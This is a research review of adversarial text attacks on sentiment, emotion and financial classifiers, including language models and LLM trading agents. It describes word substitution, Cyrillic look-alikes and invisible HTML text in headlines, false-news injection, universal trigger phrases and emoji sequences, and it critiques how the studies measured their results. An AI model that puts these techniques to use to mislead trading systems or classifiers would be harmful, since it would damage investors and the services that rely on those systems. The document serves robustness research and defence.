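The attack by Xie and colleagues is white-box because it uses gradients instead of deleting words. It treats the choice of tweet, word and substitute as weights between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights to increase the network's error, and keeps the choices with the highest weights.

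Tests of TextBugger showed that spelling checkers don't stop word replacement. The tokenizer works as intended, so the failure lies in what the model has learned about the words. A robustness certificate that covers a few character edits doesn't help either, since changing "filled" to "exercised" takes seven edits. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), TextFooler can reduce the accuracy of almost all the models it targets to below 10% while changing fewer than 20% of the words.

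But replacing a word is more likely than a typo to change the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the word replacements they analysed changed the meaning. Some of Xie and colleagues' edits did too. One turned "Top Buy Stocks" into "Top unsettled Stocks", which no longer recommends buying.

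### From wrong predictions to simulated losses

Xie and colleagues used tweets and prices for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The table shows the attack success rates when they added one tweet with one replaced word. One search method adjusts all the choices together, while the other alternates between them.

| Network | Random replacement | Joint search | Alternating search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
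| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

These rates are lower than those of the attacks on film reviews, partly because the original tweet remains in the input. When Xie and colleagues replaced the original instead of adding a copy, the attack worked much better. Allowing more altered tweets or words helped only a little. Deleting a word instead of replacing it worked less well, and against FinLSTM it did no better than deleting a random word.

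To estimate the financial damage, the researchers simulated an investor with $10,000 who bought every stock that Stocknet predicted would rise and sold it a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the money left without the attack and 43% with it. The attack therefore cost $3,200 on top of the $2,500 that the strategy lost without it. IBM Research's article *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives the same extra loss but a final value of $3,800 instead of $4,300. It also notes that traders probably don't use these academic models directly.

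The simulation may also exaggerate the loss. Xie and colleagues attacked only correct predictions, which a real attacker couldn't identify without knowing the next day's price. They put the accuracy of the best stock predictors at about 60%. If an attacker flipped such predictions without knowing which were right, about four in ten flips would correct a mistake.

### Headlines altered for a single day

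*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) attacks a more complete trading program, which combines price forecasts from a recurrent network with sentiment scores from FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. In a simulation from February 2024 to April 2025, the program traded ten large American stocks with $1 million. After trading costs, it earned 7.9% using price forecasts alone and 19.22% when it also used headline sentiment.

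The attacker can't access the program but can alter the headlines about one stock on one day, perhaps as a dishonest editor or by intercepting the news. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes, which disrupt tokenization. The other adds the words "losses and layoffs" with web code that stops browsers from displaying them.

The two attacks exploit different parts of the program. The look-alikes hardly change the sentiment score, but they stop the program from recognising which company the headline is about. Hidden text causes an error before classification, when the program extracts text that no reader can see. The classifier may still be right about the words it receives.

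Rizvani and colleagues also tested nine other models in the summer of 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model | Company recognised, original | Company recognised, look-alikes | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |
| FinLLaMA | 90.9% | 11.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| o3 Pro | 95.0% | 46.4% | 86.4% |
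| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 identified most of the disguised names, but hidden text still reversed its sentiment label for 40% of the headlines. The more expensive o3 Pro did worse on both tests, so a more powerful model isn't necessarily safer. Newer models may behave differently.

### How one day's headlines reach a trade

The program averages each day's headline scores, then averages the last seven days. If $\bar s$ is this seven-day sentiment and $\Delta$ is the forecast price change as a fraction, the signal is

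$$\Sigma=w_p\,\Delta+w_n\,\bar s,$$

where the weights $w_p$ and $w_n$ add up to 1. The program buys if the signal is above a threshold, bets on a fall if it is below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise stays out.

On 1 August 2024, for example, Nvidia had nine headlines. Hidden text in all nine lowered their average score from 0.50 to −0.89, which lowers the seven-day average by 0.20. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the seven-day average was 0.20 before the attack, the forecast is a 1% rise, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.02.

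| Headlines altered | Seven-day sentiment | Signal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.029 | Buy |
| One of nine | 0.17 | 0.026 | Buy |
| All nine | 0.00 | 0.009 | Stay out |

An editor at one news outlet might control only one of the nine headlines. Rizvani and colleagues altered every headline about the chosen stock that day, so their results don't show what such an editor could achieve. But a successful attack can have lasting effects, because the altered scores stay in the average for a week and a different trade changes how much money is available for later trades.

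They simulated the attack separately for every stock and day with at least one headline. On average, look-alikes reduced the program's return over the 14 months by 3.67 percentage points, and hidden text reduced it by 3.18. The worst case for both was an attack on Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, which reduced the return by 17.7 points, to about 1.5%. This is a loss in total return over the 14 months, although the abstract describes it as a loss of annual returns.

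Some attacks raised the victim's return. Altering Nvidia's headlines on 29 February 2024, for example, raised it by 4.58 points. In this simulation, an attacker who picked a day at random would usually lower the victim's return, but not always.

The evidence for the other models is weaker. For all nine, the reported share of days on which look-alikes affected trading equals the drop in company recognition to the nearest tenth of a point. Days differ in how many headlines they have, so separate measurements would be unlikely to match this closely. The daily figures may have come from the headline test rather than trading simulations.

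### Cleaning the headlines

Rizvani and colleagues tested a filter that converts Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters. It stopped their look-alike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. But they built the filter from the same list of letters as the attack, so it would miss other substitutions, such as "Goog|e" with a vertical bar. Converting every bar to an "l" would damage headlines that use bars as separators.

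Rizvani and colleagues didn't test a filter for hidden text. A program could extract only the text that a browser displays, but this may still include letters of size zero or white letters on a white background. Of four common tools for collecting web text, only newspaper3k removed some hidden text by default. The researchers also examined three trading platforms, found no adequate filter in any, and notified their maintainers.

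These gaps don't prove that an altered headline would reach a real trading program, because Rizvani and colleagues inserted their edits just before the model received the text. In their survey of 27 finance professionals, 16 said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news for their models. The researchers consider manipulation inside such a provider unlikely. A provider might still pass on an altered headline from a news outlet, but the researchers don't know whether providers remove such edits.

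### Other news, prices and trading limits

The number of headlines a trading program reads may not be enough to protect it from false news, although having several sources should make it harder to mislead. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested trading agents, programs in which a language model makes the trading decision, with outright false news, such as a report that a company's chief executive had been arrested. The test shows how an agent weighs one text against the rest of its information. Such a report isn't an adversarial example, because a person who believed it might also sell.

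False information changed 62% of the decisions that an agent based on GPT-4o-mini made about 15 American stocks. In a smaller test on three stocks, Wang and Saxena added 240 other headlines, and one false report still changed the decision every time. None of those headlines contradicted the report, though news from an independent source might.

Having separate copies of the model check the information helped more. In one design, three copies assessed the company's finances, its price indicators and the sentiment, and a fourth combined their assessments before the trading model decided. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the three copies debated each other instead, the rate was still 74%.

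Price data also limited some attacks. A false set of price indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when its real indicators already supported buying. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *AutoRedTrader* that price history made a Bitcoin trading agent more resistant to subtly altered news. Their attack changed 26.67% of the agent's decisions, but it also altered the agent's instructions, which an attacker who can only publish news couldn't do.

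*Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes small changes to a live price feed that fooled three prediction models, whereas Xie and colleagues assumed that an attacker can't alter price data.

Stricter trading rules reduced the number of changed decisions in Wang and Saxena's tests. On five stocks, attacks succeeded 70% of the time when the agent traded aggressively and 28% when it traded conservatively. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but 70% of attacks still succeeded on the two it had planned to buy. A limit on how much one unconfirmed report can change a position would also reduce the damage, although Wang and Saxena didn't test one.

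Changing a decision had little financial effect by itself. In a two-month simulation with $10,000 of the investor's own money and $10,000 in credit, a single false report left the investor slightly richer on average, by $30 after good news and $125 after bad news. Repeated false good news raised the final value by an average of $1,309, largely because of one stock, while repeated false bad news lowered it by $309. Wang and Saxena conclude that the attacker controls the trade, but whether it makes money depends on the market.

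### Documented market incidents

False news has moved markets. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that S&P 500 companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. CU Boulder (2025) describes another case, in which people bet that Farmland Partners' share price would fall and then published a false report about the company.

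Both cases relied on false claims that could mislead people as well as programs, and Xie and colleagues don't count the 2013 tweet as an adversarial attack. None of the studies discussed here reports a confirmed market case in which someone altered a text to fool a classifier without misleading human readers. Such a case would be hard to detect, because the owner of a program that earns 16% instead of 19% still sees a profit and can't see what it would have earned from the unaltered text.

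## Large language models as emotion classifiers: typing errors, emoji and added phrases

A large language model can label emotions without being trained for that task. The developer writes an instruction, such as "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text and classify it as 'positive' or 'negative'", and sends it to the model with the customer's message. To classify emotions, the instruction lists the emotions to choose from. The model answers in ordinary text, and a small program searches the answer for one of the permitted labels. The prompt is called few-shot if it also includes some labelled examples and zero-shot if it doesn't.

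Many commercial models return only a text answer, so an attacker often has no scores to guide a search. A mistake in the instruction can affect the label of every message. Misspellings may be less effective against these models, which learn from large amounts of imperfect writing and can often infer the intended word from context. But this inference can fail, as Charmer's success against Llama 2 showed.

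### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, replaced the missing scores with the model's stated confidence. They prompted the model for 20 guesses at a text's label, then had it rate its confidence in each guess from "Highest" (5 points) to "Lowest" (1 point). A label's score is roughly its share of all the points.

Suppose the model makes only three guesses: positive with "Highest" confidence (5 points), positive with "Medium" (3 points) and negative with "Low" (2 points). Positive gets 8 of the 10 points, or 0.8. If replacing a word lowers this to 0.6, the attacker keeps the replacement and moves on to another word.

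Formento and colleagues tested this attack on SST-2, replacing up to five words per text with synonyms. They compared it with two attacks that use only the final label and one that doesn't search.

| Attack | Information used | Success on Llama 3 8B | Success on Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Fool | None | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| TextHoaxer | Final label | 8.4% | 16.1% |
| SSPAttack | Final label | 9.7% | 14.1% |
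| Confidence elicitation | Stated confidence | 19.7% | 17.9% |

On Llama 3, successful attacks needed an average of 26 queries with stated confidence, 83 with SSPAttack and 171 with TextHoaxer. Stated confidence can therefore substitute for scores, although its advantage on Mistral is small.

The attack replaces whole words, chooses them at random and rejects any text that is too dissimilar to the original, so its low success rates don't show that these models resist misspellings. Formento and colleagues believe that stated confidence could guide other kinds of edits, but they didn't test character edits.

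A classifier with a fixed instruction wouldn't report its confidence when asked. But an attacker who knows which public model it uses can query that model directly, then submit the finished text to the classifier.

### Typing errors in the instruction

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first known as PromptBench, altered the instruction and left the reviews unchanged. If $P$ is the instruction and $\delta$ the change to it, the attack looks for

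$$\max_{\delta}\sum_{(x,y)}\mathcal{L}\big(f(P+\delta,\,x),\,y\big),$$

where the sum covers all the texts $x$ and their labels $y$. A single change to the instruction thus has to cause errors on as many texts as possible.

They measured the share of the original accuracy that each attack removed. On SST-2, TextBugger's misspellings removed an average of 25% and DeepWordBug's 18%, while TextFooler's word replacements removed 35%. The averages over all seven attacks differed widely between models:

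| Model | Share of SST-2 accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 83% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 13 billion | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 24% |
| ChatGPT | 17% |
| Flan-T5, 0.8 billion | 4% |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 3% |

The smallest model was among the most robust, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. Vicuna's performance fell well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". If so, the altered instruction disrupted the form of Vicuna's answers more than its ability to recognize sentiment.

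GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. Searching for attacks against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it with the instructions they had altered to mislead ChatGPT. GPT-4 lost more accuracy than ChatGPT did on SST-2, but only 8% on average over all 13 datasets. The standard deviation of its accuracy loss on SST-2 was 38 percentage points, so a few instructions may have caused most of that loss.

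A customer who writes a review can't normally change the developer's instruction. Zhu and colleagues meant to imitate ordinary users' mistakes, but their search selected the most damaging ones, so an accidental typo would probably do less harm. A developer could also catch a bad instruction by testing it on a few hundred labelled reviews.

AdvGLUE, a public collection from 2021, contains altered texts instead of altered instructions. Zhu and colleagues cite it among studies showing that language models of the time were not robust to such texts. It is less useful for testing newer models, because its edits were not chosen to fool them and their training data may include it.

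In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can repair its own instruction. They used DeepWordBug and TextFooler to alter instructions for Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, producing misspellings such as "Evaluane" and "clahsify". Before the model classified anything, they gave it the altered instruction and some examples of such repairs, and asked it to restore the original.

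| Repair | Share of SST-2 accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| None | 13.4% |
| One request to the model | 7.7% |
| Repeated requests, up to five | 6.5% |
| Repeated requests to a model trained for repair | 3.6% |
| Replacing words to make the instruction more predictable | 17.2% |

These figures combine misspellings and word replacements. Over three tasks, a single request to correct typos reduced the loss from misspellings alone from 7.7% to 1.6% and barely affected accuracy when the instruction was unaltered. This is good evidence that language models can correct many typos when asked to. But Agrawal and colleagues seem to have chosen the edits to attack the model without this correction step, and an attacker who knew about the step could look for misspellings that survive it.

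They also repaired only the instruction. Repairing the customer's message is riskier, because a wrong correction can change its sentiment, as when the word recogniser turned "antounding" into "annoying".

### Emoti-Attack: emoji before and after the message

*Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) puts one sequence of emoji before the message and another after it, without changing the words. The sequences can also contain typed faces such as ":)" and "QaQ". A separate sentiment model checks that both sequences have the same sentiment as the message, so a happy message should get happy emoji.

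A neural network generates the emoji sequences. It first learns from texts paired with emoji sequences to produce emoji that suit a text. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward is higher when the emoji change the target model's label and when the sequences are varied. For each message, the attacker tries the network's best 1, 3, 15 or 30 suggestions.

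The tests used two datasets. Go Emotion contains texts labelled with fine-grained emotions, and Tweet Emoji contains Twitter posts with information about their emoji. In a well-known dataset similar to Tweet Emoji, each post's label is the emoji its writer used. If Zhang used that dataset, the task was to predict an emoji rather than an emotion, and adding other emoji directly interferes with that task.

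| Model | Go Emotion, 15 tries | Go Emotion, 30 tries | Tweet Emoji, 15 tries | Tweet Emoji, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.64% | 87.52% | 84.74% | 90.58% |
| RoBERTa | 95.17% | 96.09% | 92.56% | 95.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.00% | 92.66% | 92.32% | 95.34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.37% | 85.68% | 87.10% | 90.12% |
| GPT-4o | 75.00% | 79.00% | 81.00% | 86.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.85% | 82.32% | 77.49% | 81.99% |
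| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 77.81% | 83.28% | 86.82% | 90.35% |

By these figures, the commercial models were only slightly more robust than BERT. Zhang calls GPT-4o the most robust, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on Tweet Emoji. All four of GPT-4o's rates are whole percentages, which suggests that it was tested on only 100 texts. With so few texts, a difference of three or four percentage points could be due to chance.

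The attack on BERT and RoBERTa needed an average of at most 8.1 queries per message, far fewer than Charmer. That average excludes the queries used to train the network. Zhang doesn't specify whether each target needed its own network, so the total number of queries needed to attack a commercial service is unknown.

The success rates are also not directly comparable with those of other attacks, because Zhang counts any change in the predicted label as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong. A change from "annoyance" to "anger" would count, and so would a change from a wrong emotion to the right one. Zhang reports no clean accuracy for the language models, so there is no way to tell how many of the counted changes started from a wrong prediction.

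The paper also doesn't compare the chosen emoji with random ones, or check how often a chat model changes its answer when it receives the same message twice. With 30 tries, even a small chance of a change adds up. If each try had an independent 5% chance of changing the label for any reason, at least one would succeed for

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%$$

of the messages, the same as GPT-4o's rate on Go Emotion. Fifteen tries would succeed for only 54%, while the measured rate was 75%, so this simple explanation doesn't fit. But the test may have included many borderline messages whose labels almost any addition would change.

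The single-try results are more convincing because repeated attempts can't explain them. On Go Emotion, the first suggestion changed 73% of BERT's labels and 80% of RoBERTa's. A test with random emoji would still be needed to show that the choice of emoji matters.

Zhang claims that a suitable emoji sequence exists for every text because there are so many possible combinations, but their number doesn't prove this. For example, a classifier that deletes all emoji before classifying a message gives the same label whatever the sequence.

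Such a filter would stop the attack, but it would also remove information, such as a face with rolling eyes after "Great, thanks". A service could instead compare the labels with and without the emoji, as Pajola and Conti suggest for invisible characters, and send the message to a person if the labels differ. That would flag some sincere messages too. Zhang did not test any defence or have readers judge whether the emoji also changed the feeling of the message for them.

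### One phrase for many texts

Emoti-Attack chooses emoji for each message. A universal trigger is a single phrase that an attacker can put in front of any text. The search looks for the phrase $t$ that makes a chosen wrong label $\hat y$ most likely on average:

$$\min_t\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(t;x),\,\hat y\big),$$

where $t;x$ is the phrase followed by the text. The program starts with a few arbitrary words, puts them in front of a batch of texts and computes the gradient for each trigger word. The gradient suggests replacements, as in HotFlip. The program tests them on the texts, keeps the best and repeats the process. This requires white-box access, but anyone can use the finished phrase without querying the model.

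*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) introduced the method and tested it on recurrent networks trained on SST-2. It excluded sentiment words from the triggers because "amazing" in front of a negative review might mislead a person too. Adding "comedy comedy blutarsky" to negative reviews lowered one network's accuracy on them from 86.6% to 23.6%. A second network used ELMo, an early language model that builds word vectors from characters. Adding the meaningless string "m&s~" lowered the second network's accuracy on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%.

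Such phrases look odd, so a person or a simple filter could spot them. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues tried to make them more natural in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (May 2026). Their program takes the 100 best candidates for each position and keeps those that fit a common pattern, such as adverb-adjective-noun. It uses a beam search with five partial phrases and penalises phrases that GPT-2 finds improbable.

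| Phrase before positive SST reviews | How it was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | – | 91.0% |
| bad bad bad | By hand | 37.8% |
| pointless sooooo lifeless | Best of random samples | 11.3% |
| sucks lifeless lifeless | 2019 method | 8.6% |
| irredeemably disgusting garbage | New method | As low as 4% |

Unlike the 2019 test, this one allowed sentiment words. A reader who sees "irredeemably disgusting garbage" in front of a favourable review might well call the whole text negative, or at least mixed, so most of these phrases are poor examples of adversarial attacks. Random sampling did almost as well as the 2019 gradient method, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the negative words themselves.

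Arockiaraj and colleagues don't name the model in their recent work, but it is probably an older one with a vocabulary of whole words. They built on the code from 2019, cite nothing newer than 2021, and print reviews in which a placeholder stands for unknown words. Their results therefore provide little evidence about current language models.

They also tried adversarial training. In each of 100 rounds, the program generated new triggers, added them to training reviews and retrained the model. Accuracy on negative reviews with a trigger rose from 3.0% to 48.8%, while accuracy without a trigger rose slightly, from 82.5% to 83.9%. But according to the paper, the evaluation sets contain only reviews with the label under attack, so a model that simply answered "negative" more often would improve on both measures. Testing it on positive reviews as well would have shown whether this had happened.

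A service that receives many reviews could look for identical openings and block a trigger once it appears often enough. This wouldn't work against Emoti-Attack, which can produce a different sequence for each message.

### Random typing errors in newer models

Most of the recent tests add typos at random. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) made small changes to multiple-choice questions from six standard benchmarks. These included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing common words. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful of these changes, averaged over the six benchmarks.

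| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 |

Within a model family, the larger version lost about two points less. The commercial models had no clear advantage over the open ones. Typos alone can do less damage than might be expected from these figures, since they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, one of the six tests, by only about 2%.

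Step-by-step reasoning might help with sentiment, because the model could write out the intended word before choosing a label. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5, though not on sentiment. Reasoning raised accuracy, but the average loss from three kinds of change fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The changes also made the reasoning worse. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning than the minimal setting allowed.

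Other tests also suggest that scale helps less reliably than expected. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated realistic typing mistakes for 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Small and large models both lost accuracy, and adding more examples to the prompt didn't make them more robust. Examples did reduce the damage in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, but those typos were in the instruction, and a few labelled examples can show a model the task even if the instruction is garbled.

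The closest test to emotion classification is probably in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which had 41 models sort short requests by what the user wanted. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered Qwen2.5 7B's. A developer therefore can't choose a robust model by its accuracy on clean text. The typos came from a single random draw on 500 requests, so the exact ratio may not hold in another test.

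### Edits chosen against the model

Good results with random typos are weak evidence that a model can withstand a deliberate attack. Suppose 12 of the 12,000 possible single-character edits to a sentence change its label. A random edit would succeed only once in a thousand attempts, so the model would look almost perfectly robust, but an attacker who could try every edit would always succeed. DeepWordBug's tests showed a similarly large gap between random and chosen misspellings.

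*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a good design for measuring this gap. It replaces tokens at the same positions either at random or by HotFlip's gradient method, so only the choice of replacement differs. It tests GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 but measures changes in their generated text, not in sentiment labels.

Attacks can also learn from the target's answers without access to gradients. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the edits. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. On question answering, it did more damage than an untrained version of the same program and beat a strong rival attack in four of six settings. The method seems applicable to sentiment labels, although the paper doesn't test them.

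The evidence on emotion labels is older. The commercial models in Zhang's test date from 2024. Rizvani and colleagues' headline test of GPT-5 used fixed edits rather than searching for edits that would change the model's output. No public test appears to have measured how typing errors, added emoji or trigger phrases affect the sentiment or emotion labels of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4, Grok 4 or DeepSeek V4.

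## Whether the altered text still expresses the same feeling

An attack succeeds if the classifier changes its label for the altered text but people would still give it the original one. Experiments measure the classifier's label, but most reuse the human label from the original text. If the edit changed the feeling for human readers, the classifier may have been right to change its label.

Several teams have checked whether altered texts still express the same feeling by showing them to people. Most of these teams studied attacks that replace whole words, which are the attacks most likely to change the feeling.

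### What readers make of replaced words

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and review collection. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared each altered review with its original and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning."

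TextFooler's average rating was 3.28 and GeneticAttack's was 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues propose. In one failure, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

According to Morris and colleagues, people asked how similar two texts are tend to give high ratings when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs. Studies that asked about similarity may therefore have overstated how well the attacks preserve meaning.

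The team then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
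| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's success depended on replacements that the strict rules forbid. Some of those successes may still be valid, because a strict filter also rejects some acceptable replacements. Some of the remaining successes are clear errors by the classifier. One review advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing only "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

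Changing a text's meaning can leave its sentiment intact. TextFooler turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which means something else but hardly sounds negative. Hauser and colleagues judged that 96% to 99% of word replacements changed the meaning, but those replacements may not have changed the sentiment. Researchers have to ask readers to label the altered text to find out whether the original label still holds.

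In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 adults to judge altered reviews. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers, using film and service reviews of up to 50 words. In the first part of the questionnaire, each participant saw five altered and five unaltered reviews one at a time, without knowing which were which. Participants labelled each review positive or negative, rated its grammar and clarity, and guessed whether a computer had altered it.

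| Reviews | Labels that matched the original |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% |
| IGA | 87.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| FGA | 84.2% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PSO | 63.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% |

After BAE or CLARE, readers recovered the original sentiment little more often than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit the context. These words can change the sentiment, since "good" and "bad" both fit "The food was ...". For the top four attacks in the table, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant.

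Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the original label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks can't be responsible for the whole 28%. Suppose the attacks reversed the sentiment of a share $r$ of the texts and left the rest as clear as before. Then

$$0.888\,(1-r)+0.112\,r=0.719,$$

which gives an $r$ of about 22%. If the attacks instead made texts so unclear that readers guessed, the same figures would require about 44% of the texts to be unclear. The truth is probably a mixture of the two.

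The study also helps to reconcile two earlier results. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reports that people still classified the altered texts correctly, whereas Morris and colleagues found that the attack often changed the meaning. Both can be right, because a text can keep its label even when its meaning changes. In the study, texts altered by FGA, a faster version of GeneticAttack, mostly kept their label, although participants gave them only 2.67 out of 4 for preserving the meaning.

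Participants thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the others. A clumsy sentence can still express its original sentiment, so detectable alteration is a separate weakness from changed sentiment. It matters to an attacker who also needs to deceive human readers.

### The figure of 56.5%

Hou and colleagues found much lower agreement in *TextGrad* (2022), which introduced the word-replacement attack of that name. They chose 100 SST-2 sentences that both TextGrad and BAE had successfully attacked, and four people labelled all 200 altered versions as positive or negative. On average, their labels matched the original label for 43.5% of TextGrad's versions and 39.75% of BAE's.

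The remaining 56.5% is the share of labels that differed from the original, averaged over the four people. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite it as the share of TextGrad's attacks that changed the meaning of the sentence, but nobody rated the meaning. Hou and colleagues also report no labels for the unaltered sentences, so some of the disagreement may have been there before the attack.

Even so, 43.5% is below the 50% expected from guessing, so people agreed with the fooled classifier more often than with the original label on these sentences. Counting all 100 as classifier errors is therefore hard to defend. The sample is small, though, and selecting sentences on which two attacks had both succeeded may have favoured those whose sentiment was easy to change.

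### Why a similarity score can miss a reversal

Many attacks, like TextBugger, use the similarity of sentence vectors instead of human readers. Such a vector may mostly represent the topic, the grammar and the other words, which stay the same when "good" becomes "bad".

Suppose an encoder uses three numbers for the topic of a sentence and one for its sentiment (real encoders use hundreds and don't separate them so neatly). "The food was good" becomes (3, 2, 2, 1) and "The food was bad" becomes (3, 2, 2, −1). Their similarity is

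$$\frac{9+4+4-1}{9+4+4+1}=\frac{16}{18}\approx 0.89.$$

This similarity passes TextBugger's limit of 0.8, although the sentiment has reversed. In general, if the topic numbers have a sum of squares $T$ and the sentiment number changes from $s$ to $-s$, the similarity is $(T-s^2)/(T+s^2)$. A reversal passes even the strict limit of 0.98 when $s^2$ is less than about 1% of $T$. This is more likely in a long text, where one word has less influence on the vector.

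Chiang and Lee (2022) found in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that encoders can score a sentence as about equally similar to the original whether a word is replaced with its opposite or with a synonym.

Banning opposites removes only part of the problem, because most bad replacements are neither synonyms nor opposites. Hou and colleagues obtained the 43.5% after excluding the opposites listed in WordNet, a lexical database. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the vectors TextFooler uses include, on average, about one synonym. They also checked 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, and found that only 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but "urge" belongs to a different sense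 from the one in "I highly recommend it".

### Small marks that carry feeling

Character edits leave most words recognisable, but recognising the words isn't always enough to recognise an emotion. Suppose someone answers "I'll be an hour late" with one of these:

- "fine" probably accepts the delay;
- "fine." may sound annoyed;
- "fine?!" suggests disbelief or anger.

The second reply is one edit away from "fine" and the third is two. An attack limited to two edits could therefore turn acceptance into anger, and a classifier that detected the change would be counted as fooled. Capitals ("FINE") and repeated letters ("fiiine") can also change the tone, but a cleaning step that lowercases the text removes the capitals.

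Punctuation can change how sincere a message seems to readers. In *Texting Insincerely* (2016), Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues showed people short exchanges with replies that ended with or without a full stop. People rated replies with a full stop as less sincere in text messages, but the full stop made no difference in handwritten notes. A rule for deciding which punctuation is harmless would therefore have to differ between the two.

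The experiment shows that researchers can't assume adding a full stop leaves the tone unchanged. It measured sincerity, not emotion labels, so it doesn't show how often a full stop would change "neutral" to "annoyed".

Emoji are even harder to judge, because readers disagree about the feeling they express. In a 2016 study by Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, two people rating the same image of a popular emoji disagreed 25% of the time on whether it was positive, neutral or negative. An attack that surrounds a message with emoji may therefore change its feeling for some readers and not for others, even if the emoji passed a check by a sentiment model.

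The position of a punctuation mark also matters. A question mark inside "terr?ible", as in Charmer's edits, looks like a typo, but one after "You're happy" turns the statement into a question and may express doubt.

### How often people agree on an emotion

Readers don't always agree on the emotion even of an unaltered text. To build the GoEmotions dataset, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) had people label 58,009 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or "neutral". Three people labelled each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common.

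At least two people chose the same label for 94% of the comments, but at least three did for only 31%. The 94% is high partly because two extra people labeled the hardest comments, which made a match more likely.

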